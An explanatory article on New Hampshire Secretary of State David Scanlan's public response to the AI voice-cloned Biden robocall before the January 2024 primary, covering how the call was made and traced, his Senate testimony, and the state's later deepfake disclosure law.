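# David Scanlan's public response to the AI-generated Biden robocall of January 2024

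## The 2024 New Hampshire primary and the fake Biden call

On the evening of January 21, 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a robocall, or automated call, in a voice that sounded like President Joe Biden's. The recorded message urged Democrats to skip the primary and "save" their vote for November. A New Orleans magician had made the recording with AI software for Steven Kramer, a political consultant. Some later reports wrongly date the call to primary day, January 23.

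The recording was a deepfake, which is audio, video or an image made or altered with AI so that a real person seems to say or do something they did not. Specifically, it was a voice clone, synthetic speech that software generates from recordings of a particular person to imitate their voice.

David Scanlan, a Republican, ran the primary as New Hampshire's secretary of state. He spoke to voters and reporters about the call at the time and later testified at Kramer's trial. State law required the primary, but the national Democratic Party had called it meaningless, and this odd standing shaped both the call and the trial.

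### Scanlan and his office

Scanlan, a former forester, sat in the New Hampshire House from 1984 to 2002 and led its Republican majority for the last two of those years. He then spent two decades as deputy to Bill Gardner, who ran the state's elections as secretary of state for 45 years. Scanlan succeeded him when he stepped down, taking the oath on January 10, 2022, according to NHPR's *Scanlan sworn in as New Hampshire secretary of state* (2022). The legislature elects the secretary of state every two years, and it gave Scanlan a full term that December. In 2024 he ran his first presidential primary as secretary of state.

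Scanlan lost his post as secretary of state on December 2, 2026, when lawmakers elected the Democrat Carleigh Beriont over him by 246 votes to 154. Matherly (2026) reported in *Democrats elect Carleigh Beriont as N.H. Secretary of State, ousting Scanlan* that the cause was frustration with recent Republican election laws, which was unrelated to the robocall.

The secretary of state is New Hampshire's chief election officer. He sets the date of the presidential primary, instructs local officials and tells voters how to register and vote. The New Hampshire Attorney General's Office's *Election Law* explains that the legislature has assigned that office to enforce all the state's election laws, and that its lawyers also advise and defend the secretary of state. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Enforcement of the Election Laws*, the attorney general can investigate on a signed complaint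 or on his own initiative, issue subpoenas and prosecute. As secretary of state, Scanlan could give voters accurate information about the election, but Attorney General John Formella was responsible for finding and charging the caller.

### The dispute over the date

New Hampshire has held the country's first presidential primary since 1920, and a state statute protects that position. Under the New Hampshire General Court's *Presidential Primary Election*, the primary takes place on the second Tuesday in March or on a date the secretary of state selects that is at least seven days before any other state's similar election, whichever is earlier. The secretary alone picks the date, but he has to move it up if another state moves ahead. Gardner waited to choose until the other states had settled their dates, and Scanlan kept that practice.

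The Democratic National Committee (DNC) sets the party's primary calendar and the rules for delegates to its nominating convention. In December 2022, at Biden's urging, its Rules and Bylaws Committee recommended that South Carolina vote first in 2024, followed by New Hampshire and Nevada on the same day. The full DNC approved the plan in February 2023. Biden argued that voters of color should have a say much earlier; Iowa and New Hampshire, which traditionally vote first, are each more than 90% white. South Carolina had also rescued Biden's 2020 campaign after he finished fifth in New Hampshire, according to NHPR's *New Hampshire sets Jan. 23 as presidential primary date, bucking Biden's preference* (2023).

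The DNC tried to persuade New Hampshire lawmakers to repeal the statute and let Democrats vote separately on a later day. Lawmakers of both parties declined. Scanlan and Ray Buckley, the chairman of the state Democratic Party, had said from the start that the state would not follow the new order.

In October 2023 the Rules and Bylaws Committee urged Democratic campaigns to keep their candidates' names off the New Hampshire ballot, and Biden's campaign manager announced that Biden would not file. Scanlan criticized Biden by name. In a statement reproduced in the Washington Examiner's *Biden slammed by New Hampshire secretary of state*, he called the president's decision "to shun voters" of the primary "not unexpected but still disappointing."

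On November 15 Scanlan scheduled the primary for January 23, eleven days before South Carolina's Democratic primary. He used the announcement to attack the DNC's reasoning. In remarks reported in GBH's *NH defies national Democrats' new calendar* (2023), he said the issue was whether voters or "elites on a national party committee" would choose the nominee, and that diversity was "not the real issue." He added that using racial diversity as "a cudgel" to rearrange the calendar set "an ugly precedent."

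Well before the robocall, Scanlan had defended the primary as an institution and faulted Biden for staying away from it. This was not just a Republican position, since the state's leading Democrats also wanted New Hampshire to vote first and the statute bound whoever held his office.

The DNC committee's co-chairs, Minyon Moore and James Roosevelt Jr., had told the state party in December that the winner of the January primary would receive no delegates. On January 5, 2024, they wrote to Buckley again. They called the primary a "non-binding presidential preference event" that was "meaningless," and said the state party must tell the public so. Politico published the letter the next day, a Saturday. The state party still chose its delegates that day, according to NHPR's *NH Attorney General sends cease-and-desist letter to DNC in defense of primary* (2024).

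Formella answered on January 8 with a cease-and-desist order accusing the committee of voter suppression, which means trying to stop or discourage eligible people from voting. New Hampshire's statute, RSA 659:40, forbids anyone to knowingly attempt this on fraudulent, deceptive, misleading or spurious grounds. In the order, *Unlawful Voter Suppression Cease-and-Desist Order* (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, 2024), Formella argued that the election was not "meaningless," whether or not the DNC awarded delegates, and that telling voters it was meaningless was an attempt to deter them.

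The co-chairs' statement about delegates accurately described the party's ruling at the time, though the party later seated the state's delegates. Formella did not dispute that ruling, but he objected to the conclusion that a primary without delegates was meaningless. People called the primary unsanctioned because it breached the national party's calendar, though it was lawful under New Hampshire law. Two weeks before the robocall, the state had already invoked its voter suppression law against the president's own party for discouraging people from voting in the primary.

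### The write-in campaign

The Democratic ballot listed 21 candidates, including Representative Dean Phillips of Minnesota and the author Marianne Williamson, but not Biden. In October, state and local Democrats had begun a campaign to have voters write in his name. One group, Write-In Biden, relied on signs and on volunteers who planned to visit as many of the state's 300-odd polling places as possible. A separate super PAC, Granite for America, also sought write-in votes. A pro-Biden television advertisement showed viewers how to go to the bottom of the ballot, fill in the write-in oval and write "Joe Biden."

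In its training materials, Scanlan's office told local officials to accept any write-in that showed the voter's intention, including "Joe Bidon," "Joey B." and "Joe and Kamala," according to the Anchorage Daily News' *Inside the unusual Biden write-in campaign in New Hampshire* (2024). About half the state counted ballots by machine, but Scanlan said workers would have to count the Biden write-ins by hand.

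With no delegates at stake, the campaign was trying to prevent an embarrassment. In early January, GBH's *Will the Democratic push to write in Joe Biden* (2024) described the risk that a sitting president could take a very low share of the vote in a contest that many people treat as a bellwether. Scanlan expected a thin Democratic turnout. In the Nashua Telegraph's *Scanlan lays out primary predictions* (2024), he forecast 88,000 Democratic voters in a state with 261,254 registered Democrats, compared with 322,000 people taking Republican ballots.

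A message telling Democrats to stay home would do particular damage in this primary. Phillips supporters only had to mark a printed name, but Biden supporters had to learn that a write-in was possible, decide that a contest without delegates was worth the trip, and then complete the extra steps. The write-in campaign existed to help them do this. Biden's supporters were also the voters most likely to follow an instruction from him, so obeying it would mostly reduce his total rather than his rivals'. The instruction was plausible because Biden had kept his name off the ballot and his party had told people that the vote did not matter.

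### What voters heard

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the national telecommunications regulator, later reconstructed the scheme from emails, texts, company records and an interview with Kramer. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024) includes the full message. It opens with a mention of the coming Tuesday's primary and an accusation that Republicans were trying to get Democrats and nonpartisan voters to vote in the Republican primary, followed by a favorite Biden phrase, "What a bunch of malarkey." The two central lines are "It's important that you save your vote for the November election" and "Your vote makes a difference in November, not this Tuesday." Between them is the claim that voting in the primary would only help Republicans elect Donald Trump again.

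The script uses the word "save" to suggest that a person who votes in January loses the right to vote in November, though it never says so outright. The FCC treated this suggestion as a false statement of a material fact. Formella's office evidently feared that voters would take it the same way, because its first statement, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (New Hampshire Attorney General's Office, 2024), said that voting in the primary does not prevent anyone from voting in the general election. The rest of the message is closer to the real dispute over delegates. The line about voting Democratic "when our votes count" would have sounded familiar to anyone who had followed that dispute.

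Gail Huntley, a 73-year-old Democrat who planned to write in Biden's name, got the call at about 6:25 p.m. She recognized the president's voice at once but soon decided that the call was a scam, because the advice made no sense to her. She told Swenson and Weissert (2024), in *‘What a bunch of malarkey’*, that she thought someone had taken his words out of context and that it did not occur to her that the voice was fake. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at Berkeley, reviewed the same recording and judged it a relatively low-quality fake. Huntley is only one listener, but she rejected the message because she knew how elections work, even though the voice convinced her.

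### How Kramer made and sent it

On Friday, January 19, Kramer asked a Texas company, Voice Broadcasting, for a Sunday-night robocall of probably 25,000 calls. At 8:57 the next morning he emailed his script to Paul Carpenter, the magician, who ran it through voice software from ElevenLabs and sent back two versions by 10:13. Kramer's father paid Carpenter $150 on his son's behalf. Kramer also supplied the list of people to call, whom he later described as registered Democrats who had voted before. He told Voice Broadcasting to start at 6:15 on Sunday evening and to play the recording to answering machines as well as to people who picked up.

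He chose the phone number just as carefully. Kramer spoofed the caller ID, making the call appear to come from the cellphone of Kathy Sullivan, who was asking voters to do the opposite of what the call told them. Sullivan was a former chair of the state Democratic Party and the treasurer of Granite for America, and Kramer found her number in the super PAC's federal filings. He told investigators that people in New Hampshire are more likely to answer a local number, and that he had wanted somebody connected with the write-in effort.

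With Kramer's permission, Voice Broadcasting added a closing sentence in another voice, telling listeners to call Sullivan's number to stop further calls. Some did, and her phone first rang at about 6:17 p.m. By eight o'clock she had received ten more calls from unfamiliar numbers. When she returned one, a woman told her about a message from the president. Sullivan complained to the attorney general's office the next morning. She told CNN, in a story KSL published as *Fake Joe Biden robocall urges New Hampshire voters not to vote*, that somebody wanted to suppress the write-in vote and had probably listed her number to jam her phone.

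The usual figure for the size of the operation, 5,000 to 25,000 calls, is an estimate by Nomorobo, a call-monitoring service. New Hampshire Attorney General Formella's office passed it on in its *Voter Suppression AI Robocall Investigation Update* (2024). The FCC later obtained a firmer number from company records, which showed 9,581 calls placed, the last at 7:12 p.m., or about one for every nine Democratic voters in Scanlan's forecast. That number doesn't show how many people listened to the end or stayed home because of what they heard.

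### How investigators traced it

Phone companies can trace a call from carrier to carrier even when a false caller ID hides the caller from the person who answers. Nomorobo and another monitoring firm, YouMail, helped to identify the calls, and an industry consortium called the Industry Traceback Group traced them to Lingo Telecom, the carrier that had put many of them on the network. The trail then led to Lingo's customer, Life Corporation, also of Texas, which Formella named publicly on February 6. Life's records pointed to Voice Broadcasting, a company under the same ownership, and to Voice Broadcasting's client, Kramer.

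The public learned Kramer's name from Carpenter, who went to NBC News on February 23. Three days later, Kramer confirmed he was responsible. He told Ramer (2024, *The voice in a robocall sounded like Biden*) that he wanted to warn the country about AI and was not trying to sway the primary. He had done ballot-access work for Phillips, but he said he had acted alone, and Phillips's campaign denied any involvement.

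Kramer's conduct at the time fits that account poorly. On the morning after the calls, he sent Carpenter a link to a news story with the message "shhhhhhh." According to Carpenter, Kramer also said that spoofing made the call untraceable and asked him to delete their emails. Kramer said he had planned to keep quiet only until after the South Carolina primary in late February. Even if that is true, his warning depended on deceiving voters two days before an election. New Hampshire later prosecuted him, and the FCC fined him $6 million.

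None of this was known when the story broke on Monday, January 22, the day before the primary. Officials had the recording and Sullivan's complaint, but no suspect.

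## What Scanlan told voters and the press in January 2024

Scanlan first heard about the robocall on Sunday, when reporters began phoning him to ask about a call in Biden's voice, according to his sworn testimony to a Senate subcommittee three months later. The transcript is in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2025). He said the weekend had gone smoothly until then, with ballots delivered and polling places ready. On Sunday night he "went to bed that night wondering what was up." He talked with the attorney general's office on Monday morning, and it became apparent that someone had used AI to imitate the president. He then gave interviews.

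His other accounts differ on the timing. In *Testimony of David Scanlan, New Hampshire Secretary of State*, his written statement for the same hearing, Scanlan (2024) said that voters' complaints began reaching his office and the attorney general's on Sunday, January 21. In an October 2024 interview with Watkins, *How to avoid misinformation around the elections*, he said that the call came "literally a day before" the primary and that he started getting reports when he woke up. He said that he had not yet heard the recording and did not know how many people had received it or who was behind it. His office's 2025 award application, *Historical Statues Can No Longer Stay Silent* (New Hampshire Secretary of State, 2025), again dates the first reports to Sunday.

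These versions are mostly compatible. The calls went out on Sunday evening, so Scanlan could have received a few puzzling questions from reporters that night and learned the details the next morning. The October version leaves Sunday out. His sworn account is more detailed and closer to the events, so it is the more reliable one.

### The interview and the official warning

The written instruction to ignore the call came from Attorney General Formella's office, which issued a release on Monday morning telling voters to "disregard the content of this message entirely." The office asked anyone who had received the call to email its Election Law Unit with the time, origin and content. It described the message as an apparent attempt to suppress votes and said the voice seemed artificial "based on initial indications." The release did not mention Scanlan. Governor Chris Sununu, also a Republican,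 called the robocall an illegal act of voter suppression.

Scanlan told NBC10 Boston the same day that he knew about the messages and the investigation. The station's report, *Fake Biden robocall pre-NH primary appears illegal, AG says* (2024), quotes him as saying the deepfake "reinforces kind of a national concern" about how AI might harm elections and campaigns. He called this "a new area in elections" that officials would have to study, and said misinformation and disinformation needed "a quick response." He added that voters "have to take some responsibility, too," by understanding the facts and "not believing everything they see."

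Scanlan does not tell people to ignore the call or describe it as voter suppression in any of those quotations. In the NBC10 story, Formella's office and Sununu use that language. Scanlan later told the senators that all three offices had informed voters that the message was illegal voter suppression and that they should ignore it and vote. According to the 2025 application, he gave several interviews to local, national and international media, denouncing the call and assuring people that their primary votes would count. This is plausible, since NBC10 was only one of the outlets he spoke to, but the claim comes from Scanlan and his office.

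The assurance that votes would count had a limited meaning in this primary because of the dispute over delegates. Scanlan could promise that local officials would count every ballot, but not that the national party would award delegates based on the result.

His accounts also differ on who led the response. In October 2024 he said that the attorney general's office "jumped out very quickly" and that his own office then amplified its message through the press. In the award application, Formella and Sununu amplified Scanlan's message instead. The October version fits the evidence better. Formella's release was out on Monday morning, when Scanlan was still learning what had happened, and enforcing the election laws was Formella's job. Scanlan's office also had a reason to give him the leading role in an award application.

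Scanlan's office does not appear to have issued its own written warning. The New Hampshire Secretary of State's *News, Notices & Press Releases* lists his turnout forecast on January 19 and then nothing until an award announcement on January 30. A robocall warning could be missing from the list, which also omits his November 15 release on the date of the primary, reproduced in the Town of Nottingham's *Presidential Primary Date Announced* (2023). But the 2025 application, which lists press releases as supporting material, has none from January 2024 either. Scanlan probably relied on interviews and left the written notice to Formella.

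Scanlan's remark about voters' responsibility was better advice for checking the call's claim than for judging its voice. A voter could ask a local election official whether voting in January would stop them from voting in November. Few people could have judged from a phone call whether the voice was Biden's, and Gail Huntley, the Democrat who rejected the call's advice as nonsense, had believed the voice. Some voters did check, including those who phoned Kathy Sullivan, whose number Kramer had spoofed. CyberScoop's *New Hampshire robocall kicks off era of AI-enabled election disinformation* (2024) describes a relative texting her about a call that seemed to come from her or her husband.

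### Why Scanlan thought the response worked

Scanlan gave two reasons. In his written testimony he said that he, Formella and Sununu had promptly delivered "a unified message." He also credited the press, which had come to New Hampshire in large numbers for the primary. He told the senators that reporters look for something to cover when an election is running smoothly, and that when the robocall surfaced "they jumped all over it." In October he said it was fortunate that the national media were in the state and "hungry for news like that."

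The press reported and fact-checked the calls before the polls opened on Tuesday. NBC News reported them first, according to Michigan Public (2024), which carried the story on Monday. That day the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, confirmed that the call was fake and that Biden had not recorded it, ABC News reported in *Fake Biden robocall urges New Hampshire voters to skip their primary* (Pezenik and Shepherd, 2024). The fact-checking site PolitiFact rated the message "Pants on Fire," its harshest rating, in *Fake Joe Biden robocall in New Hampshire tells Democrats not to vote* (Sherman, 2024).

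Scanlan's explanation leaves out the White House's denial, which may have mattered more than his own. The call was aimed at Biden's supporters, who had good reason to believe his spokeswoman about whether he had recorded it. Timing also helped, because Kramer's calls ended on Sunday evening and officials and reporters had all of Monday to answer them. Calls on Monday night would have left them only a few hours.

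Senator Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the hearing, argued that other elections would not have these advantages. He said a deepfake of Biden attracts national attention, but one in a city council or state legislative race probably would not. If the local newspaper has closed or lost its staff, there may be nobody to check the claim and publish a correction. Scanlan's account supports this argument, because the reporters who spread the officials' warning were in New Hampshire to cover a presidential primary and would not have been there for a town election. A secretary of state could still issue a warning in a small race, but far fewer people would hear it.

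Senator Mazie Hirono of Hawaii raised the different problem that a correction reaches people only after they have heard the fake. Scanlan said his office was trying to make voters more aware of what to expect during an election. He acknowledged that some deepfakes are extremely realistic and that he did not know how to "deal with that in real time."

### Did the call keep people home?

On primary day Scanlan toured polling places with Cait Conley, an official from the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, to try to judge how big the problem was. He told the senators that this was difficult to determine. He nevertheless said that "every indication" was that voters had taken part, citing record turnout, and that the call "did not seem to have an impact" on the election. Blumenthal replied that nobody could be certain how people would have voted without the calls. Scanlan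 agreed, saying "we truly don't know what the impact was." He had also said in his written testimony that it was hard to know whether the robocall had kept anyone from voting.

Scanlan had predicted 88,000 Democratic ballots, a low figure that the Nashua Telegraph attributed largely to Biden's absence from the ballot. His office first counted 121,152, according to AllSides' *Voter turnout for New Hampshire primary exceeds secretary of state prediction* (2024). The later total is 123,996, or 41% above the forecast, according to ElectionStats' *Raymond Michael Moroz*, a results page named after a minor candidate. Biden won with 79,100 write-in votes, or 64%, and Dean Phillips came second with 24,377. New Hampshire Public Radio's *How write-in votes broke down in the 2024 NH primary* (2024) reports that some Democrats wrote in Republicans, including more than 4,700 who chose Nikki Haley.

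The gap between forecast and turnout does not prove that the call failed, because the forecast was a rough guess about an unusual contest. On the Monday before the vote, in NBC10 Boston's *The calm before the storm*, Scanlan was still asking how much enthusiasm the write-in campaign had created and whether voters would respond. His Republican forecast of 322,000 missed the first count by only 1,166 ballots, but he told NHJournal, a local political news site, that picking the number was "part science, part art, but mostly luck." He underestimated interest in the Democratic primary, but the result does not show how many more people would have voted if Kramer had never sent the message.

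The record is real but narrow. The closest earlier comparison is 1980, when President Jimmy Carter faced a serious challenge from Senator Edward Kennedy and Democrats cast 107,911 votes, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *1980 President Democratic Primary*. In 2012, when Barack Obama had no major opponent, they cast 60,756, according to the same database's page *Benjamin Linn*. Turnout is much higher when a party has no incumbent, as it was for Democrats in 2016 and 2020. The 2020 Republican total (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Explore the Data on 2020 N.H. Primary Turnout, Party Registration Patterns*, 2020) was also higher than the 2024 Democratic total, even though Donald Trump was the incumbent. The final 2024 Republican total comes from The Green Papers, an election-results site.

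| New Hampshire primary | Incumbent president running in it | Votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| 1980 Democratic | Jimmy Carter | 107,911 |
| 2012 Democratic | Barack Obama | 60,756 |
| 2016 Democratic | None | 249,542 |
| 2020 Democratic | None | 298,377 |
| 2020 Republican | Donald Trump | About 156,000 |
| 2024 Democratic | Joe Biden | 123,996 |
| 2024 Republican | None | 324,575 |

Scanlan was also right that the Republicans set a turnout record, passing their previous high of nearly 286,000 in 2016. The two parties' combined turnout ranked only fourth, according to PBS's *Voter turnout in 2024 New Hampshire GOP primary eclipses record* (2024).

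These are raw vote counts, and the Democratic total rose by only 15% between 1980 and 2024, while New Hampshire's population grew by about half. Scanlan overstated turnout in October 2024, when he told Watkins that the percentage of voters turning out in both primaries was "very, very high." Fewer than half of registered Democrats voted. The state had more than twice as many registered Democrats as votes cast in the Democratic primary, and some of those votes came from people registered with no party, who can vote in either primary in New Hampshire.

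A robocall on this scale could have kept people home without visibly changing the turnout total. If 1% of the calls kept home someone who would otherwise have voted, the attorney general's estimate of 5,000 to 25,000 calls would mean 50 to 250 lost votes, and the FCC's later count of 9,581 calls would mean about 96. The highest of these figures is 0.2% of the Democratic vote, while Scanlan's forecast was off by about 36,000 votes. The 1% is only an assumption, but even at 10% the loss would be no more than 2,500 votes. Record turnout therefore doesn't show whether the call stopped nobody or hundreds of people. Publicity about the call could even have brought some voters out.

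The call certainly did not change who won, as Scanlan told Watkins. Biden beat Phillips by 54,723 votes, more than twice the highest estimate of the number of calls. In the same interview, Scanlan doubted that many voters had been fooled, and he called this a tribute to them. He had much less evidence that few were fooled, since neither turnout nor the result shows what people who answered the call believed.

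A better test would use voting records to compare turnout among the people on Kramer's call list with turnout among similar Democrats who were not on it. Scanlan cited no such study. Even such a study could reliably detect a drop in turnout only if it were about one point or more, because fewer than 10,000 people were called. Many of them may never have listened to the message, which would make any effect harder to detect.

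## What Scanlan asked for afterwards: disclosure, prosecution and voter education

On April 16, 2024, Scanlan testified about the robocall before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. Kramer had admitted his role by then, but New Hampshire had not yet charged him. In his written statement, Scanlan asked for a disclosure on any message to voters that contains AI-generated content, quick prosecution of people who try to suppress votes, and more resources for voter education.

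### How much AI mattered

Scanlan wrote that AI was "only a tool to accomplish the goal" and that a live impersonator could have done the same thing. He told the senators that the call was "kind of primitive," but he worried about how easily someone with little experience of AI had made it. He expected video to be worse, because it could show a candidate in a compromising situation that never happened, or an election official giving voters false information.

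He was right about this robocall. Kramer needed only one recording, which a good Biden impressionist could have made. With AI, he didn't have to find an impressionist, and the job was quick and cheap.

The comparison doesn't fit the attack that another witness expected. Ben Colman, head of the detection company Reality Defender, described the robocall as a single prerecorded fake sent to many people. He predicted live calls that would converse with one person at a time in the voice of a husband, a wife or a boss. Such a call could also tell an election official that a polling place had moved, according to the hearing record published by the Senate Judiciary Committee. An impressionist who can record one message for thousands of voters still can't hold thousands of separate conversations in the voices of their relatives. Colman was making a forecast, and he sells protection against this kind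 of call, but "only a tool" is not a good description of the attack he described.

Scanlan wanted to stop material that was "intentionally deceptive and malicious," not every imitation. He said he had seen AI clips of politicians doing funny things, which were funny but "also quite obvious." He was relying on two tests, whether the audience can tell that a clip is fake and whether its maker meant to deceive them. The tests can conflict, because a realistic parody may fool people who see it without its original caption, even though its maker intended a joke. In his written statement, Scanlan asked where satire protected as free speech becomes illegal, and he left the question open.

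### Federal and state roles

Senator Blumenthal asked whether federal criminal penalties for this kind of deception would help. Scanlan said yes, at least for national elections. He expected attacks on those elections to be organized nationally or from abroad, and he wanted "uniformity and the power of the Federal Government" to slow them down. He said state law enforcement should still handle local incidents, with federal help where useful.

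The robocall doesn't fit neatly into either category, because it targeted one state's primary but people in other states made and sent it. The state brought a prosecution, and the federal government imposed a fine. In February, two months before Scanlan testified, the FCC had also restricted robocalls that use AI-generated voices.

Scanlan thought states should take the lead in informing voters because each state runs its elections differently. Senator Hirono was skeptical, asking, "Are they, though?" Scanlan replied that a successful deepfake could "bring down an election," so the message to voters had to be uniform. He did not explain who would make the message uniform if each state delivered its own.

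Some states warned voters in advance that year. The Vermont Secretary of State (2024) released a webpage and two public service videos in early October, and New Mexico ran a statewide campaign, according to the New Mexico Secretary of State's *Seeing is No Longer Believing* (2025). These general warnings partly answer Hirono's objection that corrections come after the fact, but they cannot identify a specific false message before it arrives.

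Senator Sheldon Whitehouse of Rhode Island asked where criminal law had gaps. Scanlan said that New Hampshire's investigation was probably the first of its kind in an election and that officials would have to learn from it. He offered to report back once it was finished. Prosecutors tried Kramer under the state's existing laws, and a jury acquitted him in June 2025.

### The federal bills

Akin's *Senate Judiciary Committee Explores Deepfakes* (2024) lists several bills that Blumenthal promoted at the hearing. The Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act would prohibit deceptive political deepfakes. The NO FAKES Act would require a person's consent before someone else makes a digital copy of them. A third bill would clarify that Section 230, the law that shields online services from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI companies. Scanlan supported a federal role but did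 not endorse any of these bills by name.

In May 2024 the Senate Rules Committee approved three bills on AI in elections, including the ban on deceptive deepfakes, all introduced by its chair, Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota. Truthdig's *Senate Panel Advances Bills to Combat AI in Elections* reports that the only one to win Republican votes would have created voluntary guidelines for election officials. News21, a student journalism project, later reported that the bills had stalled, while the FCC and the Federal Election Commission argued over which of them should regulate AI in campaigns. That Congress ended in January 2025 without passing any of the bills.

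The same subcommittee focused less on elections when it returned to deepfakes in May 2025. Its new chair, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, opened by talking about artists and children, as the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* shows. The NO FAKES Act was still a proposal in June 2026, according to the legal information site Recording Law.

### House Bill 1596

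New Hampshire moved faster, and House Bill 1596 was already going through the state legislature when Scanlan testified. The bill covered deepfakes of candidates, and he asked lawmakers to protect election officials too, so that voters could keep trusting them. The final law does cover election officials, although it is unclear whether his request was the reason. Sununu signed it on August 2, 2024, a day after its official effective date, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *Requiring a disclosure of deceptive artificial intelligence usage in political advertising* (2024).

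The law defines a deepfake as media in which someone has digitally altered a person's face, body or voice so that the person appears to be someone else, or to say or do something they never did. During the 90 days before an election, nobody may distribute an AI-made message that they know, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate, an election official or a party on the ballot. The ban does not apply if the message carries a disclosure stating that AI manipulated or generated the material and that it "depicts speech or conduct that did not occur."

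The format of the disclosure depends on the medium:

| Medium | Required disclosure |
|---|---|
| Image | Easily readable text, at least as large as any other text in the image |
| Video | The same, on screen for the whole video |
| Audio | Spoken clearly at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in longer recordings |

A candidate or official depicted in a deepfake can ask a court to stop its publication and can sue the sponsor for damages. Voters cannot sue under this section, but any voter can complain to the attorney general, who can prosecute the sender or order them to stop. The penalty section of the same chapter, published by the New Hampshire General Court, makes a violation a misdemeanor for an individual and a felony for an organization. News reports about a deepfake are exempt if they acknowledge the doubts about it, and broadcasters paid to run an advertisement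 are exempt if they leave its disclaimer in place.

The law also exempts satire, which it does not define, and imitations that depend mainly on a human impersonator working without AI. Scanlan had told the Senate that a live impersonator could have achieved the same result as Kramer's software, but this law would not have applied if Kramer had hired one. The state's voter suppression statute applies to the deception regardless of the tool used.

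It is also uncertain whether House Bill 1596 would have covered the Biden robocall. The New Hampshire General Court's *Political Expenditures and Contributions* says the state's political advertising rules apply to presidential primaries, and Kramer sent his calls two days before one. But the law refers to a deepfake "of a candidate, election official, or party on the state or local ballot," and Biden's name was not on the ballot, so a defendant could argue that the law excludes write-in candidates. The phrase "on the state or local ballot" probably describes only the party, since election officials do not appear on ballots in that role, but a court would have to decide.

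In 2025 lawmakers from both parties tried to widen the law. House Bill 630 would have replaced the law's references to AI with references to any digital technology that can produce realistic fakes, so conventional audio edits would also have needed a disclosure. The House killed the bill 201 to 169 on March 20, according to the New Hampshire General Court's *preventing the dissemination of deepfake materials of political candidates before an election* (2025). As of August 2026, the General Court's *Synthetic Media and Deceptive and Fraudulent Deepfakes* listed no amendments to the original section.

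Lawmakers also passed a separate criminal law against the fraudulent use of deepfakes, which took effect in January 2025. It lets victims sue and bars lobbyists who have used deepfakes from registering, according to Akin's *New Hampshire Imposes New Regulations on AI and Criminalizes Deepfakes* (2024).

In his October 2024 interview, published in the Concord Monitor, Scanlan called House Bill 1596 "a good start" but not "the solution." He said the bill's purpose was to tell people that a deepfake was artificial so that they could decide for themselves how truthful it was. He also said his office had received no complaints about AI-generated calls or images since the robocall. The law had been in force for less than three months at the time.

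### Would disclosure have helped?

Klobuchar had warned at the hearing that voters might not notice "a little label" under a convincing video of a candidate. She thought labels suited some uses of AI but wanted a ban on the worst deepfakes. New Hampshire's rules on size and repetition address part of her objection, and a spoken notice at the start of the Biden call would have been hard to miss.

The bigger problem is that a person who wants to deceive voters has no reason to add the notice. Since 2004, New Hampshire has required prerecorded political messages to identify who is behind them and who is paying for them, and since 2010 it has banned misleading caller ID on campaign calls. Each violation carries a $5,000 civil penalty. Kramer's recording named no sponsor, and he sent it from Kathy Sullivan's number, so there is little reason to think he would have obeyed a third rule.

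Colman raised the same objection to watermarks, hidden signals that software can put into AI-generated audio so others can identify it later. He said bad actors will use tools that leave the watermark out. Blumenthal replied that he assumed nobody would follow the rules voluntarily, and compared the problem to speeding, where the law needs a way to catch and punish people. On this view, a disclosure law is still useful against someone like Kramer because it gives prosecutors a simpler case. They would have to prove that he sent an unlabeled deepfake and knew, or should have known, that it was one, but not that he meant to keep anyone from voting.

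A disclosure requirement could even help people trying to deceive voters. If most honest campaigns label their AI content, voters may take a missing label as a sign that a video is real, which would make an unlabeled deepfake more credible.

### The talking statues

Voter education was the only one of the three measures that Scanlan could carry out himself, and he had started on it before the robocall. In 2022 he set up a bipartisan Special Committee on Voter Confidence, which heard 111 people in person and recommended teaching voters to recognize false information. In July 2024 he used a federal election security grant to hire IDEEUH Media. His office released three 90-second videos on September 3, two months before the general election.

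The videos use AI to animate statues of famous New Hampshire figures, according to the Secretary of State's award application. Daniel Webster, the 19th-century senator, tells a young voter to "VET" (verify, educate and think first) a strange message on his phone. The Revolutionary War general John Stark warns two tourists about phishing, messages that trick people into opening harmful links or giving away information. In the third video, the antislavery senator John Parker Hale argues with Franklin Pierce, the only president from New Hampshire. Scanlan then tells viewers to "compare before you share" and points out that his office has just made statues talk.

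Checking a claim with a reliable source works however realistic the fake is. Stark's video also tells people to look for incorrect grammar, but that is a poor test now that AI can write fluent messages for scammers.

Scanlan's office did not report whether the videos changed anyone's behavior. The "Impact/Results" section of its application describes the intended audiences and cites a national survey in which 52% of adults found it difficult to tell what was true in election news, but it gives no viewing figures and does not compare viewers with other voters. Elsewhere, the application cites a November 2024 poll in which 91% of New Hampshire residents were confident that the state had counted their vote accurately. The poll had no questions about the videos and did not test whether people could recognize a deepfake.

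At the hearing, Colman described a more demanding kind of training, in which companies send their own employees fake phishing emails over weeks or months and then show them which ones they fell for. He said this was the only method he had seen work, and suggested trying something similar with the public. He was drawing on his experience with corporate clients. An election office that sent voters fake election messages would be taking an obvious risk. Unlike a short video, though, his method gives people practice and feedback.

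### How well voters can spot a fake

Scanlan's approach depends heavily on voters checking what they hear. Yet he told Klobuchar that many of them believe what they see on their phones "without question." He saw this as a reason for more education, but it also casts doubt on whether vigilance alone will be enough.

At the hearing, Colman played three clips of Blumenthal's voice and asked the room which were real. All three were fake. This was not a controlled test, but it illustrated how hard it is to judge a voice by ear. Blumenthal joked that people should have known because he was not a fan of the Royals, the Kansas City baseball team. His joke relied on the same clue Gail Huntley had used, the content of the message rather than the voice. Experts and officials also disagreed about how convincing the robocall was. Klobuchar said it was "just impossible to tell" that the voice was not Biden's,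 while Scanlan found the call primitive and the forensics expert Hany Farid rated it a fairly poor fake.

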